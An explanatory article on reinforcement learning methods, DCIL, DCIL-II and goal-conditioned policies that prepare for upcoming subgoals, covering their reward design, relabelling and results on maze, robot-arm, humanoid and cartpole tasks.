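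### From a demonstration to a list of goals

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Most methods need many demonstrations, often including the expert's action at every step. DCIL needs only the sequence of states from a single demonstration, so it can use recordings such as motion capture, which show how a body moved but not the commands a robot would need to move that way.

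DCIL first projects the demonstrated states into the goal space. In its main test, a car in a maze, the projection keeps the car's position and drops its heading, so the demonstration becomes a curve on the map. DCIL cuts the curve into pieces of equal length, and the end of each piece becomes a goal. For each piece, it also stores the full demonstrated state at the start and a time limit of 1.25 times the number of steps the expert took.

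This rule requires no knowledge of the task, but it doesn't account for where the route turns. A goal can fall just before a corner, where the heading matters most. The demonstration contained a suitable heading, but the projection removed it, so a car that learns only to reach positions may arrive facing the wrong way.

An earlier method, PBCS, kept this information by requiring the agent to get close to each complete demonstrated state, but Chenu and colleagues note that it worked poorly with complex robots. Their second test uses a simulated robot arm, Fetch, whose state consists of 604 numbers. A goal specifies only the gripper's position and whether it is holding the object, so the gripper can reach the right place at an angle or speed that makes grasping impossible.

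### The chaining bonus

DCIL trains one goal-conditioned policy on all the pieces. Reaching any goal ends the episode as far as the critic is concerned, which would normally make the objective myopic. DCIL compensates by changing the reward for success:

R(s, gᵢ) = 1 + V(s, gᵢ₊₁) if state s satisfies goal gᵢ, and 0 otherwise

V(s, gᵢ₊₁) is the chaining bonus. To compute it, the algorithm finds the action the actor would choose for the next goal in the state where the agent arrived, then uses the critic's estimate for that action.

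Suppose the car reaches a goal with two more to follow. Without discounting, the arrival is worth 1 + 2 = 3 if the car can go on to reach both. If it arrives with its nose against a wall and can reach neither, the arrival is worth 1 + 0 = 1. The bonus of 2 covers both later goals because the value for the next goal already includes the bonus for the one after it.

The chaining bonus serves the same purpose as Dietterich's pseudo-reward, but DCIL learns the values along with the policy, so programmers don't have to guess them.

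The agent still has to find a good arrival before it can learn to prefer one. If only a few headings at a goal allow the car to continue, the agent may rarely arrive with one of them by chance. DCIL uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that also rewards randomness in the choice of actions, so the agent tries different ways of reaching the same goal.

### Overshoot: carrying on from the actual arrival

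In each training run, DCIL chooses a goal, favouring those with a low success rate, and places the agent in the demonstrated state at the start of the piece leading to that goal. If the agent reaches the goal within the time limit, DCIL immediately gives it the next goal and a new time limit. The agent continues from where it arrived, with the same heading and speed. Chenu and colleagues call this the overshoot mechanism.

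Overshoot lets the agent practise each piece from the states it reaches as well as from the expert's starting state, so some states that were initially bad starting points become usable. For example, the car may learn to correct a slightly wrong heading. Practice can't help if the heading makes a collision unavoidable, so the car also needs the bonus to avoid arriving with such a heading.

Chenu and colleagues removed each mechanism in turn in the Dubins Maze, where the car, like the one described earlier, can't turn on the spot. They used ten demonstrations and three training runs for each. The two versions with the bonus outperformed the two without it, and only the full version reproduced the expert's route in every run. Adding overshoot to the bonus made success rise faster during the first 50,000 steps. The bonus therefore mattered more than overshoot, as one would expect for this kind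 of car.

### Comparisons with other single-demonstration methods

In the same maze, Chenu and colleagues compared DCIL with three other ways of learning from one demonstration:

- Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each state.
- Backplay starts the agent near the end of the demonstration and moves the starting point back as it improves.
- PWIL rewards the agent for keeping its states and actions close to the expert's.

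DCIL solved the maze within 100,000 steps, while none of the other methods solved it within a million. Chenu and colleagues attribute this mainly to DCIL's short training runs, since PWIL trains on full-length episodes and Backplay's episodes grow longer as training proceeds. The comparison is therefore better evidence for dividing the task into pieces than for the bonus. The methods also had different advantages. PWIL and behavioural cloning received the expert's actions, which DCIL did not, but PWIL always had to start from the same state.

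On the Fetch task, in which the arm has to grasp an object and put it on a shelf, DCIL learned about a thousand times faster than Backplay. This figure is less reliable because the Backplay results came from another group's paper, and Chenu and colleagues couldn't reproduce them with that group's code. They also left out about 10% of DCIL's own runs, in which the critic's estimates diverged and the agent failed.

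### DCIL-II: the sequence becomes part of the state

The chaining bonus doesn't combine well with hindsight relabelling. DCIL relabels half of each training batch with substitute positions, which aren't on the list of goals, so they have no next goal and earn no bonus. The agent therefore learns to reach these positions without learning to prepare for what follows, as it does for listed goals.

Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, solved this by replacing the bonus with a different decision process. In DCIL-II, the agent's input is (s, i, g), where s is the ordinary state, g is the current goal and i is that goal's place in the sequence. The switch from one goal to the next becomes part of the transition rule:

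- If the next state s′ satisfies g, the agent receives a reward of 1, the index becomes i + 1 and the goal becomes gᵢ₊₁.
- Otherwise the reward is 0, and the index and goal stay the same.

Only the final goal is terminal. After any earlier success, training pulls the critic's estimate towards

1 + γV(s′, i + 1, gᵢ₊₁)

For a listed goal, this target is almost the same as in DCIL, except that the next goal's value is discounted by one step. The important difference is that when DCIL-II relabels data with a position ḡ that the agent reached, it keeps the index i and sets the next goal to gᵢ₊₁. The agent learns the value of passing through ḡ and then continuing along the route, so each accidental success can also teach it which arrivals are useful.

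The difference appeared in the critics' value estimates for a car with two goals. After 15,000 training steps, the estimated value of good arrivals at the first listed goal was about 2 under both methods. For substitute goals, the estimate was about 2 under DCIL-II but only about 1 under DCIL.

### Why the agent needs the index

Suppose a demonstrated route passes through the same junction twice, turning left the first time and going straight the second time. Two training runs may contain an identical step into the junction, one from each pass, and relabelling can give both steps the junction as their goal. Without an index, the critic receives the same input for both steps, but one target includes the value of turning left and the other includes the value of going straight.

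The process is then no longer Markov, because the next goal depends on something the agent can't observe. Chenu and colleagues argue that this makes the learned values unstable. Adding the index removes the ambiguity, since the state, goal and index together determine the next goal. The index also distinguishes the final goal, which ends the episode, from the earlier ones.

In 15 training runs each in the maze and on the Fetch task, DCIL-II learned both tasks faster than the original DCIL and two reduced versions of DCIL-II. One reduced version kept the index but removed the explicit goal, which made relabelling impossible, and the agent explored poorly. The other removed the index and treated every goal as terminal, so no value passed from one goal to the previous one.

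This supports combining relabelling with value from later goals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the index. Of the three alternatives, the one without an index also lost the value of later goals, so the case for the index rests on the mathematical argument.

Serris and colleagues call the algorithm DCIL-II in the 2025 preprint of *A tale of two goals* and STIL in the 2026 version.

### Humanoids and a two-legged robot

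Chenu and colleagues also tested DCIL-II on robots that have to keep their balance. A humanoid could jump towards the first position in a sequence, reach it in mid-air and land in a posture from which it can't continue. The goals specified only a small part of each robot's state, as the table shows.

| Task | Numbers in the state | What a goal specifies | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins Maze | 3 | Position of the car | 22 |
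| Fetch | 604 | Positions of gripper and object | 12 |
| Humanoid walking | 378 | Position of the torso | 15 |
| Humanoid standing up | 378 | Position of the torso | 12 |
| Cassie running | 67 | Position of the pelvis | 19 |

In the walking task, only DCIL-II's average score passed 1,100 within two million training steps, which corresponds to walking about 10 metres in the 200 steps allowed. The test was somewhat unfavourable to PWIL, which had learned humanoid walking from one demonstration in earlier work. Chenu and colleagues had added the robot's horizontal position to its state so that the position could serve as a goal. PWIL doesn't use goals, so it had to learn to ignore these extra inputs, which slowed it down.

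In the other humanoid task, the robot starts on its back and has to raise its torso above 1.4 metres. DCIL and DCIL-II both learned to stand, but DCIL-II learned much faster, in about 253,000 steps. Behavioural cloning also did surprisingly well. The first few actions largely determine the whole movement, so small copying errors have less time to build up.

Chenu and colleagues also used a simulated version of Cassie, a two-legged robot. DCIL-II learned to move it 15 metres through 19 pelvis positions in an average of 707,000 training steps. The pelvis followed the demonstration closely, but the feet moved quite differently. The robot also started slightly above the ground and learned to land by folding and unfolding its legs, which the demonstration didn't show. The agent evidently found its own configurations for getting from one goal to the next.

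These step counts exclude the training of the agents whose demonstrations DCIL-II learned from. The Cassie demonstration came from an agent that had trained for 18 million steps with a detailed, hand-designed reward. The humanoid demonstrations also came from agents trained with richer rewards.

Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2023), in slides for *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, describe a use where the demonstration could be much easier to produce. A robot would compute a rough plan of a movement, then quickly train a policy to carry it out. They estimate that fast simulators can run 200,000 to 500,000 training steps per second, and aim to learn from one rough demonstration in 500,000 steps. They met that target on the standing task but not on Cassie.

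### What the demonstrated starting states contribute

Like DCIL, DCIL-II starts training runs from states along the demonstration. This is easy in a simulator but very hard with a real humanoid, because someone would have to place it in mid-stride with every joint moving at the right speed.

Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2024) explain in *Single-Reset Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* why these starting states matter so much. Each one is also a good state in which to arrive at the previous goal, because the expert went on from there to reach the next. The agent needs only a short run from that state to reach the next goal, so the critic soon learns that the state is valuable. Because of that value, the agent then prefers similar arrivals when it practises the previous goal.

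If every run starts at the beginning, the agent has to reach all the earlier goals before it can practise a later one. Until it has reached the second goal at least once, good and bad arrivals at the first are both worth about 1, so it has no reason to prefer a good one and may keep arriving badly. If it never arrives well, it never reaches the second goal and never learns what was wrong with its arrivals at the first. Rewarding useful arrivals is therefore not enough unless the agent also experiences what they lead to.

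Near misses waste training time too. A car that passes just outside a goal may be unable to turn back, but it keeps aiming for that goal until the run ends, even if it could have reached the next one.

### Training from a single starting state

The single-reset version of DCIL adds three mechanisms to DCIL-II. Two of them use the demonstration to raise the value of good arrivals.

Demonstration steps from the demo buffer make up 20% of each training batch. These steps include a successful arrival at every goal, so the critic learns to assign high value to such arrivals even if the agent hasn't yet produced one. However, the demonstration must now include the expert's actions, which DCIL-II didn't need.

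Value cloning needs only the demonstrated states. It calculates the return the expert would have earned from each state and trains the value function to match it. For example, if the expert reached the last two goals 5 and 15 steps after a given state, that state is worth 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.80 at a discount factor of 0.9.

Approximate goal switching deals with near misses. For each goal, the algorithm records the highest Q-value the agent has had two steps before reaching it. When the agent's Q-value reaches that threshold in a later run, the algorithm gives the agent two more steps and then switches to the next goal, whether or not the agent has reached the current one.

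Chenu and colleagues tested these mechanisms over ten training runs in the maze and on the Fetch task. The demo buffer worked better than value cloning in both. Approximate goal switching helped considerably in the maze, which had 17 goals, but reduced performance on Fetch, which had 7. Chenu and colleagues suggest that switching is less necessary with a shorter sequence of goals, and that the Q-value threshold may be unreliable when the state has hundreds of dimensions.

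Value cloning succeeded in only 65% of the Fetch runs. In the rest, the arm never learned to grasp the object. The value function was correct for the demonstrated states, but the agent rarely visited states like them, so those values had little effect on its behaviour. The expert had approached the object slowly, while discounting encouraged the agent to reach each goal as fast as possible. Making the agent's actions more random didn't solve the problem.

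The single-reset version removes one obstacle to using the method on real robots, but it either works less reliably on the more complex task or requires the expert's actions. Chenu and colleagues suggest training a model to infer missing actions from consecutive states. They had earlier proposed that the robot learn to return to useful starting states by itself, or learn skills it can reverse. All experiments with the three versions were in simulation.

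### One fixed sequence

The index resolves the ambiguity at a junction only because the list of goals never changes. Goal 8 always follows goal 7, so the number 7 is enough to identify what comes next. If the demonstration turns left at a junction, no input can direct the agent to turn right. Turning right would require another demonstration and more training.

Serris and colleagues point out that DCIL-II can imitate a single trajectory but can't reach an arbitrary goal. When different final goals lead to different routes, the same index can have many possible successors. Their extension to any final goal replaces the index in the policy's input with a second goal.

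## A car in a hallway: training for the goals that follow

In *A tale of two goals*, Serris and colleagues tested their extension on a car that must reach any position in a maze. A planner supplies a different sequence of goals for each destination, and the car is physically able to drive every route the planner proposes.

### The hallway

The environment, Dubins Hallway, is the maze of corridors from the first example of the chaining problem. The agent only steers, and each goal is a position. Each training episode has a random starting position and a random goal. For evaluation, the car starts in the main corridor and has to reach each of five fixed goals in separate trips of about 40 steps. The planner finds the shortest path on a hand-drawn graph of waypoints.

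A crash leaves the car stuck but brings no penalty, so the agent loses only the rewards for later goals. An agent whose objective leaves out later goals loses nothing by crashing just after it reaches the current one.

The environment takes its name from the mathematician Lester Dubins, who in 1957 worked out the shortest paths for a vehicle that only drives forward and has a minimum turning radius R. Its motion follows three equations:

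ẋ = cos α, ẏ = sin α, α̇ = u

Here α is the heading and u is the steering, which must lie between −1/R and 1/R. The shortest path between two positions with given headings consists of straight lines and arcs of radius R.

*On Efficient Computation of Shortest Dubins Paths Through Three Consecutive Points* (Sadeghi and Smith, 2016) studies paths on which such a vehicle must pass through a middle point but can do so at any heading, like the car at a waypoint. If the points are at least 4R apart, the shortest path has two arcs of equal length that meet at the middle point and turn the same way, so the vehicle makes half of the turn before the point and half after it.

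Suppose the points are far apart and the route bends 90° at the middle one. The car should cross that point heading about 45° from its original direction, to the left if the route bends left and to the right if it bends right. So the best heading at that point differs by about 90° depending on where the car goes next.

Turning late also takes more space. A car that drives straight to the waypoint before turning needs a distance R of free space ahead. A car already halfway through its turn at the waypoint needs only about 0.29R, although it has to approach slightly to the outside of the turn. Turning late makes the path longer in open country and can make the car hit the wall in a corridor.

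### Two faults in the myopic agent

Serris and colleagues call the myopic agent in these experiments SAC+HER+SEQ. It follows the usual one-subgoal design and learns with Soft Actor-Critic and hindsight relabelling. It has a fault in its input and another in its objective.

The policy's input doesn't include the next goal, so the policy can't adapt its approach to the turn that follows. The objective is also at fault because the critic treats the current goal as terminal, so the car's heading on arrival doesn't affect the value.

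Correcting only one of these faults isn't enough. If the policy received the next goal but the critic still counted rewards only up to the current one, training wouldn't reward the agent for using the extra information. If the critic counted later goals but neither network received them as input, the agent could learn only the way of reaching the current goal that worked best on average.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives an example in which the objective is the only problem. It adds a heading to Dietterich's taxi so that turning incurs an extra penalty, which doubles when a passenger is on board. The taxi's state includes the passenger's destination, so the policy has the information it needs to prepare for the second part of the trip.

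White gave each transition its own discount. With a discount of 0 at the pick-up, the value of the rest of the trip had no effect on the approach. The taxi minimised its turns on the way to the passenger but incurred larger penalties for turning afterwards, for a total reward of −8. Raising the discount at the pick-up to 0.1 let a tenth of the later value count, which was enough to change the taxi's approach and improve the total to −7.7. Both routes have the same number of moves, so the difference comes entirely from the turns.

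The exact point where the value stops also matters. In a third version, White set the discount to 0 for every move into the pick-up square with the passenger on board, instead of only for the pick-up itself. The taxi then drove out of the square and back in indefinitely, because each return kept the penalties for the rest of the journey from counting.

*VaDar* (2026) reports the same fault in simulated kitchen tasks, where a robot trained only on its current subgoal puts a kettle down in the way of the next object.

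### How long a detour is worth

Suppose the car can reach its current goal badly after 10 steps, leaving it unable to continue, or well after 12 steps, with the next goal 10 steps further on. If a reward after k steps is worth γᵏ and γ = 0.98, as in the hallway experiments, the two arrivals have these values:

| | Current goal only | Current and next goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bad arrival after 10 steps | 0.817 | 0.817 |
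| Good arrival after 12 steps | 0.785 | 0.785 + 0.641 = 1.426 |

As in the earlier example of the car, counting the next goal reverses the preference.

But counting both goals doesn't always lead to a good arrival. If the good arrival takes d extra steps and the next goal is k steps beyond it, an agent that counts both goals prefers the good arrival only if

γᵈ(1 + γᵏ) > 1

The time to the first goal cancels out because it delays both options equally. With γ = 0.98 and k = 10, the condition is 0.98ᵈ × 1.817 > 1, which holds for detours of up to 29 steps. At 30 steps, the good arrival is worth slightly less than the bad one, and the agent drives into the wall even with a perfectly accurate critic.

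The longest detour the agent will take depends strongly on the discount factor and the distance to the next goal. The table gives this length in steps.

| Steps from the current goal to the next | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 29 | 64 |
| 40 | 2 | 18 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 | 31 |

Adding a third goal, another 10 steps on, raises the limit on worthwhile detours at γ = 0.98 from 29 steps to 45. Placing goals closer together also raises it, because the reward for the next goal is discounted less. In the hallway, a whole trip takes about 40 steps and a good approach to a junction should need only a small detour, so the limit probably matters little. It could matter in a task where the agent has to back up or take a much longer route to reach one goal in a good position for the next.

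### Putting the goals into the decision process

To correct both faults, Serris and colleagues extended the decision process so that it includes the changes of goal. The agent's input becomes (s, g, f), where s is the ordinary state, g is the current goal and f is the final goal, which stays the same throughout the episode. After each action leads to a new state s′, the process works as follows:

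- The reward r is 1 if s′ satisfies g, and 0 otherwise.
- If s′ satisfies g, the new current goal g′ is the first goal on the planner's route from s′ to f. Otherwise g′ = g.
- Training pulls the critic's estimate Q(s, a, g, f) towards r + γQ(s′, a′, g′, f), where a′ is the policy's action in the new situation. If s′ is terminal, the target is r alone.

Whether a state is terminal depends on the final goal, not the current one. In the hallway, the episode ends early only when the car reaches the final goal, f. When the car reaches an earlier goal, it collects a reward of 1 and continues to the next.

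Suppose the car reaches a junction with two more goals on its route, 10 and 20 steps away. If it can reach both, the target for the step into the junction is 1 + 0.98¹⁰ + 0.98²⁰ ≈ 2.48. If it is about to hit the wall, the target is 1. The difference is the value of what follows the current goal. ALisp learned this value as a separate term, Qₑ, while here a single critic learns the whole sum.

Without f in the input, the process wouldn't be Markov, because two cars with the same s and g could have different next goals. DCIL-II needs its index for the same reason.

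Leaving out f would also corrupt the critic's estimates. Suppose half of the trips turn left at the junction and half turn right, with two more goals in either direction. A car that arrives pointing left gets a target of 2.48 on trips to the left and 1 on trips to the right. A critic without f can't distinguish these trips, so it learns the average, about 1.74. It learns the same average for a car that arrives pointing right, so the policy isn't trained to prefer either heading.

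The whole remaining sequence of goals would also make the process Markov, but the input would be larger. The final goal is enough because the planner is a fixed function, so s′ and f together determine the next goal.

### Choosing the second goal

GCP-final trains a policy on this process with Soft Actor-Critic. The policy receives the current goal and the final goal, and its objective includes the rewards for every goal on the route.

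GCP-N uses the same learning algorithm, but when the policy acts, its second goal is the N-th goal of the current plan instead of the final goal. If fewer than N goals remain, the policy receives the last one. With GCP-2, the policy therefore receives the next two goals. Each time the car reaches a goal, the planner computes a new route and both goals move forward.

In training, however, the critic treats the second goal as fixed and final. Suppose the plan is A, B, C. GCP-2 starts with the pair (A, B), and its critic counts the rewards for reaching A and then B, but none after that. The agent therefore has an incentive to reach A in a configuration from which it can go on to B, but no incentive yet to reach B in any particular configuration. By the time it is driving towards B, its input is (B, C), so it prepares for C.

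Serris and colleagues compare this to model predictive control, in which a controller optimises a short stretch of the future, carries out the first part and then optimises again. Planners for Dubins vehicles have used a similar approach. Sadeghi and Smith mention a method by Ma and colleagues that builds a path through an ordered list of points by considering only the next few points at each step.

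A short horizon works only if preparing for the next N goals is enough. A car might reach A in a configuration that lets it reach B, but only in a way that prevents it from continuing to C. GCP-final doesn't have this weakness in principle, but it has to learn values over the whole route and handle any position in the maze as its second goal. GCP-2 only needs to handle positions that come second in some plan. Experiments with larger N, described later, test this trade-off.

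### Relabelling two goals

Hindsight relabelling now replaces two goals. For 80% of the sampled steps, the algorithm picks two later times in the same episode at random. The position at the earlier of the two becomes the current goal, and the position at the other becomes the final goal.

Suppose the car should have turned left at a junction but drifted past it, through a point P and then a point Q. Relabelling can turn this into a successful trip to P and then Q. For the step in which the car reaches P, the algorithm sets the reward to 1 and replaces the stored next goal, which came from the old route, with the first goal on the planner's route from P to Q. Without this replacement, the critic would learn from a change of goal that the planner would never make.

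Serris and colleagues tested how much each replacement matters by leaving it out, in the hallway and in three other tasks described in later sections. The table shows final success rates, averaged over 50 training runs.

| Task | GCP-2 | Current goal not relabelled | Final goal not relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in hallway | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ball in maze | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Pole on cart | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
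| Walking humanoid | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

In the ball maze, removing relabelled current or final goals changed the success rates little but made learning much slower. GCP-2 reached 99% success after about 21,000 steps with full relabelling, compared with 67,000 without relabelled current goals and 47,000 without relabelled final goals.

GCP-final depended even more on relabelling the final goal. Without it, success fell from 1.00 to 0.23 in the hallway and to 0.14 in the ball maze. This is probably because the real final goals are often far away, so an agent trained only on those goals has few examples of reaching them to learn from. Relabelling supplies final goals that the agent did reach, which are closer on average.

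The pole task was an exception, as GCP-final did better without relabelled final goals (0.92) than with them (0.78). On the humanoid, it failed with or without relabelling.

### Results in the hallway

Serris and colleagues also trained a final-goal agent, SAC+HER, which receives only the destination and does not use the planner. The table compares it with the other agents across 50 training runs. The number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

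| Agent | Goals in the policy's input | Rewards in its objective | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-goal agent | Final | Final goal | 0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Myopic agent | Current | Current goal | 0.20 ± 0 |
| GCP-2 | Next two | Next two goals | 1.00 ± 0 |
| GCP-final | Current and final | Every goal on the route | 1.00 ± 0 |

A success rate of 0.20 with no variation means that the myopic agent reached one of the five test goals in every run. This suggests that the failure is systematic, because some runs would probably have done better than others if the agent had only needed more practice.

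The final-goal agent and the myopic agent use the same training objective but receive different goals while they act, so they also collect different experience. The agent succeeded in 86% of trips when its goal was the destination, but in only 20% when the planner gave it a sequence of feasible subgoals leading there. The subgoals hurt performance because each one left out the route beyond it, which should have determined how the car arrived at that subgoal.

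The final-goal agent struggles to reach distant goals. The hallway is small enough that this matters only occasionally, but the agent failed almost completely in the longer ball maze.

Both GCP agents solved the hallway in every run, but GCP-2 learned faster. It reached 99% success after an average of about 63,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for GCP-final.

The experiment doesn't measure how much each of the myopic agent's two faults contributed, because the GCP agents correct both at once. Two more agents would have separated the effects: one that receives the next goal but has a critic that stops at the current one, and one whose critic continues past the current goal but whose networks receive only that goal. White's taxi shows that a fault in the objective alone can produce a worse route, but her taxi still completed its trip.

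### What the critics learned

The 2025 preprint of *A tale of two goals* presents two decision processes. In one, the agent receives the current and final goals, as in GCP-final. In the other, it receives the next two goals. When the agent reaches the first, the second becomes the current goal, so relabelling doesn't involve the planner. The published version uses one process for both agents, which differ only in the second goal that the policy receives while acting.

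The preprint also used a different learning algorithm, TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given situation. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. The discount factor in the hallway was 0.95, and each agent was trained 10 times. Serris and colleagues found the same overall pattern. The myopic agent levelled off at 20%, the final-goal agent reached slightly more than half of the test goals, and both agents with two goals reached all of them. The myopic agent's failure therefore doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm.

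The preprint tracks the critics' estimates during individual trips. The myopic agent's estimate rose towards 1 as the car approached each goal. When the car reached its second goal in a position from which it was too late to turn, the estimate dropped abruptly to 0. The critic correctly gave this position a low value once the new goal applied, but that value never counted against the approach that had led there.

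The agent with the next two goals often had an estimate above 1, which means it predicted that it would reach both. Its estimate ended at 1, the reward for the last goal. The final-goal agent's estimate was almost flat, so little of the reward at the destination had reached the earlier states.

For the agent with the current and final goals, an ideal critic's estimate would start high and drop by about one reward at each goal. The actual estimate reflected only the next two or three goals. This agent still reached every destination, which suggests that the hallway requires little preparation beyond the next turn or two.

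### What the comparison leaves open

In the hallway, all the agents used the same learning settings, mostly taken from the original Soft Actor-Critic paper. Serris and colleagues limit their conclusions to these settings because they didn't tune each agent separately. Tuning might well improve the final-goal agent or change the learning speeds.

It is less likely to help the myopic agent. At any discount factor below 1, the agent's objective favours the quicker arrival, even if it is a bad one. With no discounting, good and bad arrivals are worth the same. If the policy doesn't receive the direction of the next turn, no setting can supply it. Randomness in the policy might produce some good arrivals, but the objective wouldn't reinforce them.

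A larger limitation is that the planner in these experiments was fixed and always proposed feasible routes. Serris and colleagues expect the method to work with a learned planner too, if the planner is trained first and its goals are good enough. They didn't test misleading goals, which could do extra harm to an agent that prepares for them in advance.

Training the planner and the policy at the same time would be harder. The planner selects the next goal in the extended process, so every change to the planner also changes the process the critic is learning. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same dependence in a two-level system where the upper level sets a new goal every T steps. There, the lower level's state includes its goal, so its transition probabilities depend on the upper level's policy.

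The myopic agent avoids this difficulty because its goal never changes within its training data. This stability comes from ignoring context, much as it did with Dietterich's subtasks.

Each time training uses a stored step in which a GCP agent reached its current goal, the planner picks the next goal again, so old data don't preserve the choices of an earlier planner. The critic's estimates can still be out of date, and the critic would have to keep relearning them as the planner changed.

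Serris and colleagues argue that a smaller N should make training more stable because fewer of the planner's choices then affect the agent's objective. They point out that in GCP-2 the agent's input can change only from (A, B) to (B, B), whatever the planner does. This is always true of the preprint's two-goal process, but in the published procedure, relabelling can pair two positions that are far apart, and the planner may then insert another goal between them. The published GCP-2 therefore isn't completely independent of the planner during training, and nobody has yet tested how stable it would be alongside a planner that is still learning.

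## A ball in a maze and a pole on a cart: when reaching a goal ends the episode

In the hallway, the car can get stuck after one bad arrival at a subgoal, which ends the trip. Serris and colleagues also tested their agents on a ball in a maze and a pole on a cart, where an agent can usually recover from a bad arrival but loses time. The ball's episode ends when it reaches the final goal, but the cart has to stay at its target and keep the pole up. This difference changes how an agent learns to arrive, and the myopic agent approaches every subgoal as if it were the final goal.

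### The two tasks

In SnakeMaze5, the agent pushes a ball through a maze by applying a force in two directions. The state is the ball's position and velocity. A goal is a position, which the ball reaches by coming within 0.45 of it at any speed and in any direction. Training episodes start and end at random places, but the test uses only the hardest goal.

The original environment limits the ball's velocity to 5 metres per second in each direction, according to its documentation, Farama's *Point Maze*. At that limit the ball could take sharp turns at full speed, which made the task fairly easy, so Serris and colleagues doubled the limit. With the same braking force, a ball at the new limit needs about four times as much room to stop, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. They didn't raise the limit further because collisions became unstable and the ball sometimes passed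 through walls. They report results only for the higher limit. The myopic agent would probably lose less time at the original one.

In GC-Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart along a line while balancing a pole on it. The state is the cart's velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The goal is the distance from the cart to its target, so the agent can use the same skill to move two units to the right from anywhere on the line. The cart reaches its target when it comes within 0.05 of it. The episode ends early only if the pole tilts too far.

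### How the ending changes the best arrival

For the myopic agent and GCP-2, the discount factor is 0.99 in both tasks. If reaching the goal ends the episode, an arrival after k steps is worth

0.99ᵏ

The ball's speed on arrival doesn't appear in this formula. Braking makes k larger and brings no reward, so the best policy gets the ball to the goal as soon as it can, usually at high speed.

If the episode continues, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal. Arriving after k steps and staying there is worth

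0.99ᵏ × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.99ᵏ / (1 − 0.99) = 100 × 0.99ᵏ

Suppose a cart can either cross its target at speed after 20 steps, staying within range for 3 steps, or brake and stop there after 30. Crossing without coming back is worth about 2.4, while stopping is worth about 74. The best policy therefore arrives later so that it can stop at the target.

The value of 100 assumes that the rewards go on indefinitely, but training episodes have a time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes episodes that end because of something in the environment, such as a fallen pole, from those that run out of time. The learning target should be the reward alone when the environment ends the episode, but it should still include the estimated value of the next state when time runs out. Otherwise, the critic will learn that no more reward was available. Serris and colleagues'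 training procedure follows this rule by storing the two kinds of ending separately and leaving out the next state's value only at terminal states.

Ending the episode at the goal encourages an agent to get there quickly only if the rewards are suitable. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a low-level agent whose reward depends on how similar its state is to the goal. When the rewards were negative, the agent could ignore its goal and head for an easier terminal state, because ending the episode stopped the penalties. When the rewards were positive and grew as the agent approached the goal, it avoided terminal states, often even when one of them was the goal. For example, if an agent earns 0.9 per step beside a terminal goal and 1 for entering it, waiting outside is worth up to 90 at a discount factor of 0.99.

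A designer can also require the agent to stop at the goal before the episode ends. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a task in which a two-jointed arm receives −1 per step until its fingertip reaches a target at nearly zero speed, so the arm has to brake even though the episode ends there. This suits a final target, but at a subgoal it would require a stop that the rest of the route may not need.

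### One habit for every subgoal

The myopic agent's input doesn't show whether more goals will follow, so the agent treats each subgoal as it learned to treat a final goal.

In the maze, this means reaching subgoals at high speed. The ball then can't turn sharply enough and bounces off the walls. Suppose it can reach a subgoal at a corner in 10 steps but then needs 40 more to recover and reach the next one. If it slows down, it reaches the first subgoal in 12 steps and the next in 25 more. The fast approach takes 50 steps in total and the slow one 37. If only the current goal counts, the fast approach is worth 0.904 and the slow one 0.886, so the agent learns the fast approach even though the whole trip takes longer.

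On the cart, the same agent brakes before every subgoal because it has learned that staying at a goal brings a long series of rewards. But as soon as the cart comes within range, the planner replaces the subgoal with the next one, and the cart has to speed up again. Braking is also awkward because the pole has to lean backwards while the cart slows down, so the cart may first have to speed up briefly to tilt it.

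### Which goal ends the episode

In the extended decision process described in the previous section, the agent's input includes a second goal, and reaching the current goal brings up the next one. To compare the learning targets, let D(s′, g) be 1 if state s′ is terminal for goal g, and 0 otherwise. The myopic agent's target is

r + γ(1 − D(s′, g)) Q(s′, a′, g)

For the GCP agents, it is

r + γ(1 − D(s′, f)) Q(s′, a′, g′, f)

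Here g′ is the goal that applies after the step, and f is the second goal in the input, which training treats as final. The table gives the target for a step that reaches a goal.

| Event | Myopic agent | GCP agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ball reaches a subgoal | 1 | 1 + γQ(s′, a′, g′, f) |
| Ball reaches the final goal | 1 | 1 |
| Cart reaches a subgoal | 1 + γQ(s′, a′, g) | 1 + γQ(s′, a′, g′, f) |
| Cart reaches the final goal | 1 + γQ(s′, a′, f) | 1 + γQ(s′, a′, f, f) |

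The GCP agents' targets at a subgoal have the same form in both tasks. The tasks differ only at the final goal, where the ball's episode ends and the cart's continues.

Performance in the maze improves because only the final goal ends the episode. With this change, an approach that leaves the ball unable to turn lowers the value of what follows. In the corner example, the slow approach has a value of 1.576 and the fast one 1.509 when both goals are counted.

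The cart needs a different correction because its goals were never terminal. The change of goal helps here because a subgoal now gives a reward of 1 once instead of 1 per step, so the agent gains nothing by staying. Suppose the cart can either cross the first target after 20 steps and stop at the second after 60, or stop at the first after 30 and at the second after 80. The table compares the two plans.

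| Plan | First target only | Both targets |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first target | 74.0 | 45.5 |
| Cross the first target at speed | 2.4 | 55.5 |

GCP-2 has no separate signal for when to stop. When only one goal is left, the policy receives that goal in both inputs, and it has learned to stay at the goal when the inputs match. Earlier in the trip, it prepares to stop at the second of its two goals, but both inputs advance to later goals before it gets there, so it no longer needs to stop. If two goals are close together, the agent may start braking for the second before it reaches the first. This could explain why the trained agent still slowed down slightly at subgoals.

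### Slow trips with high success rates

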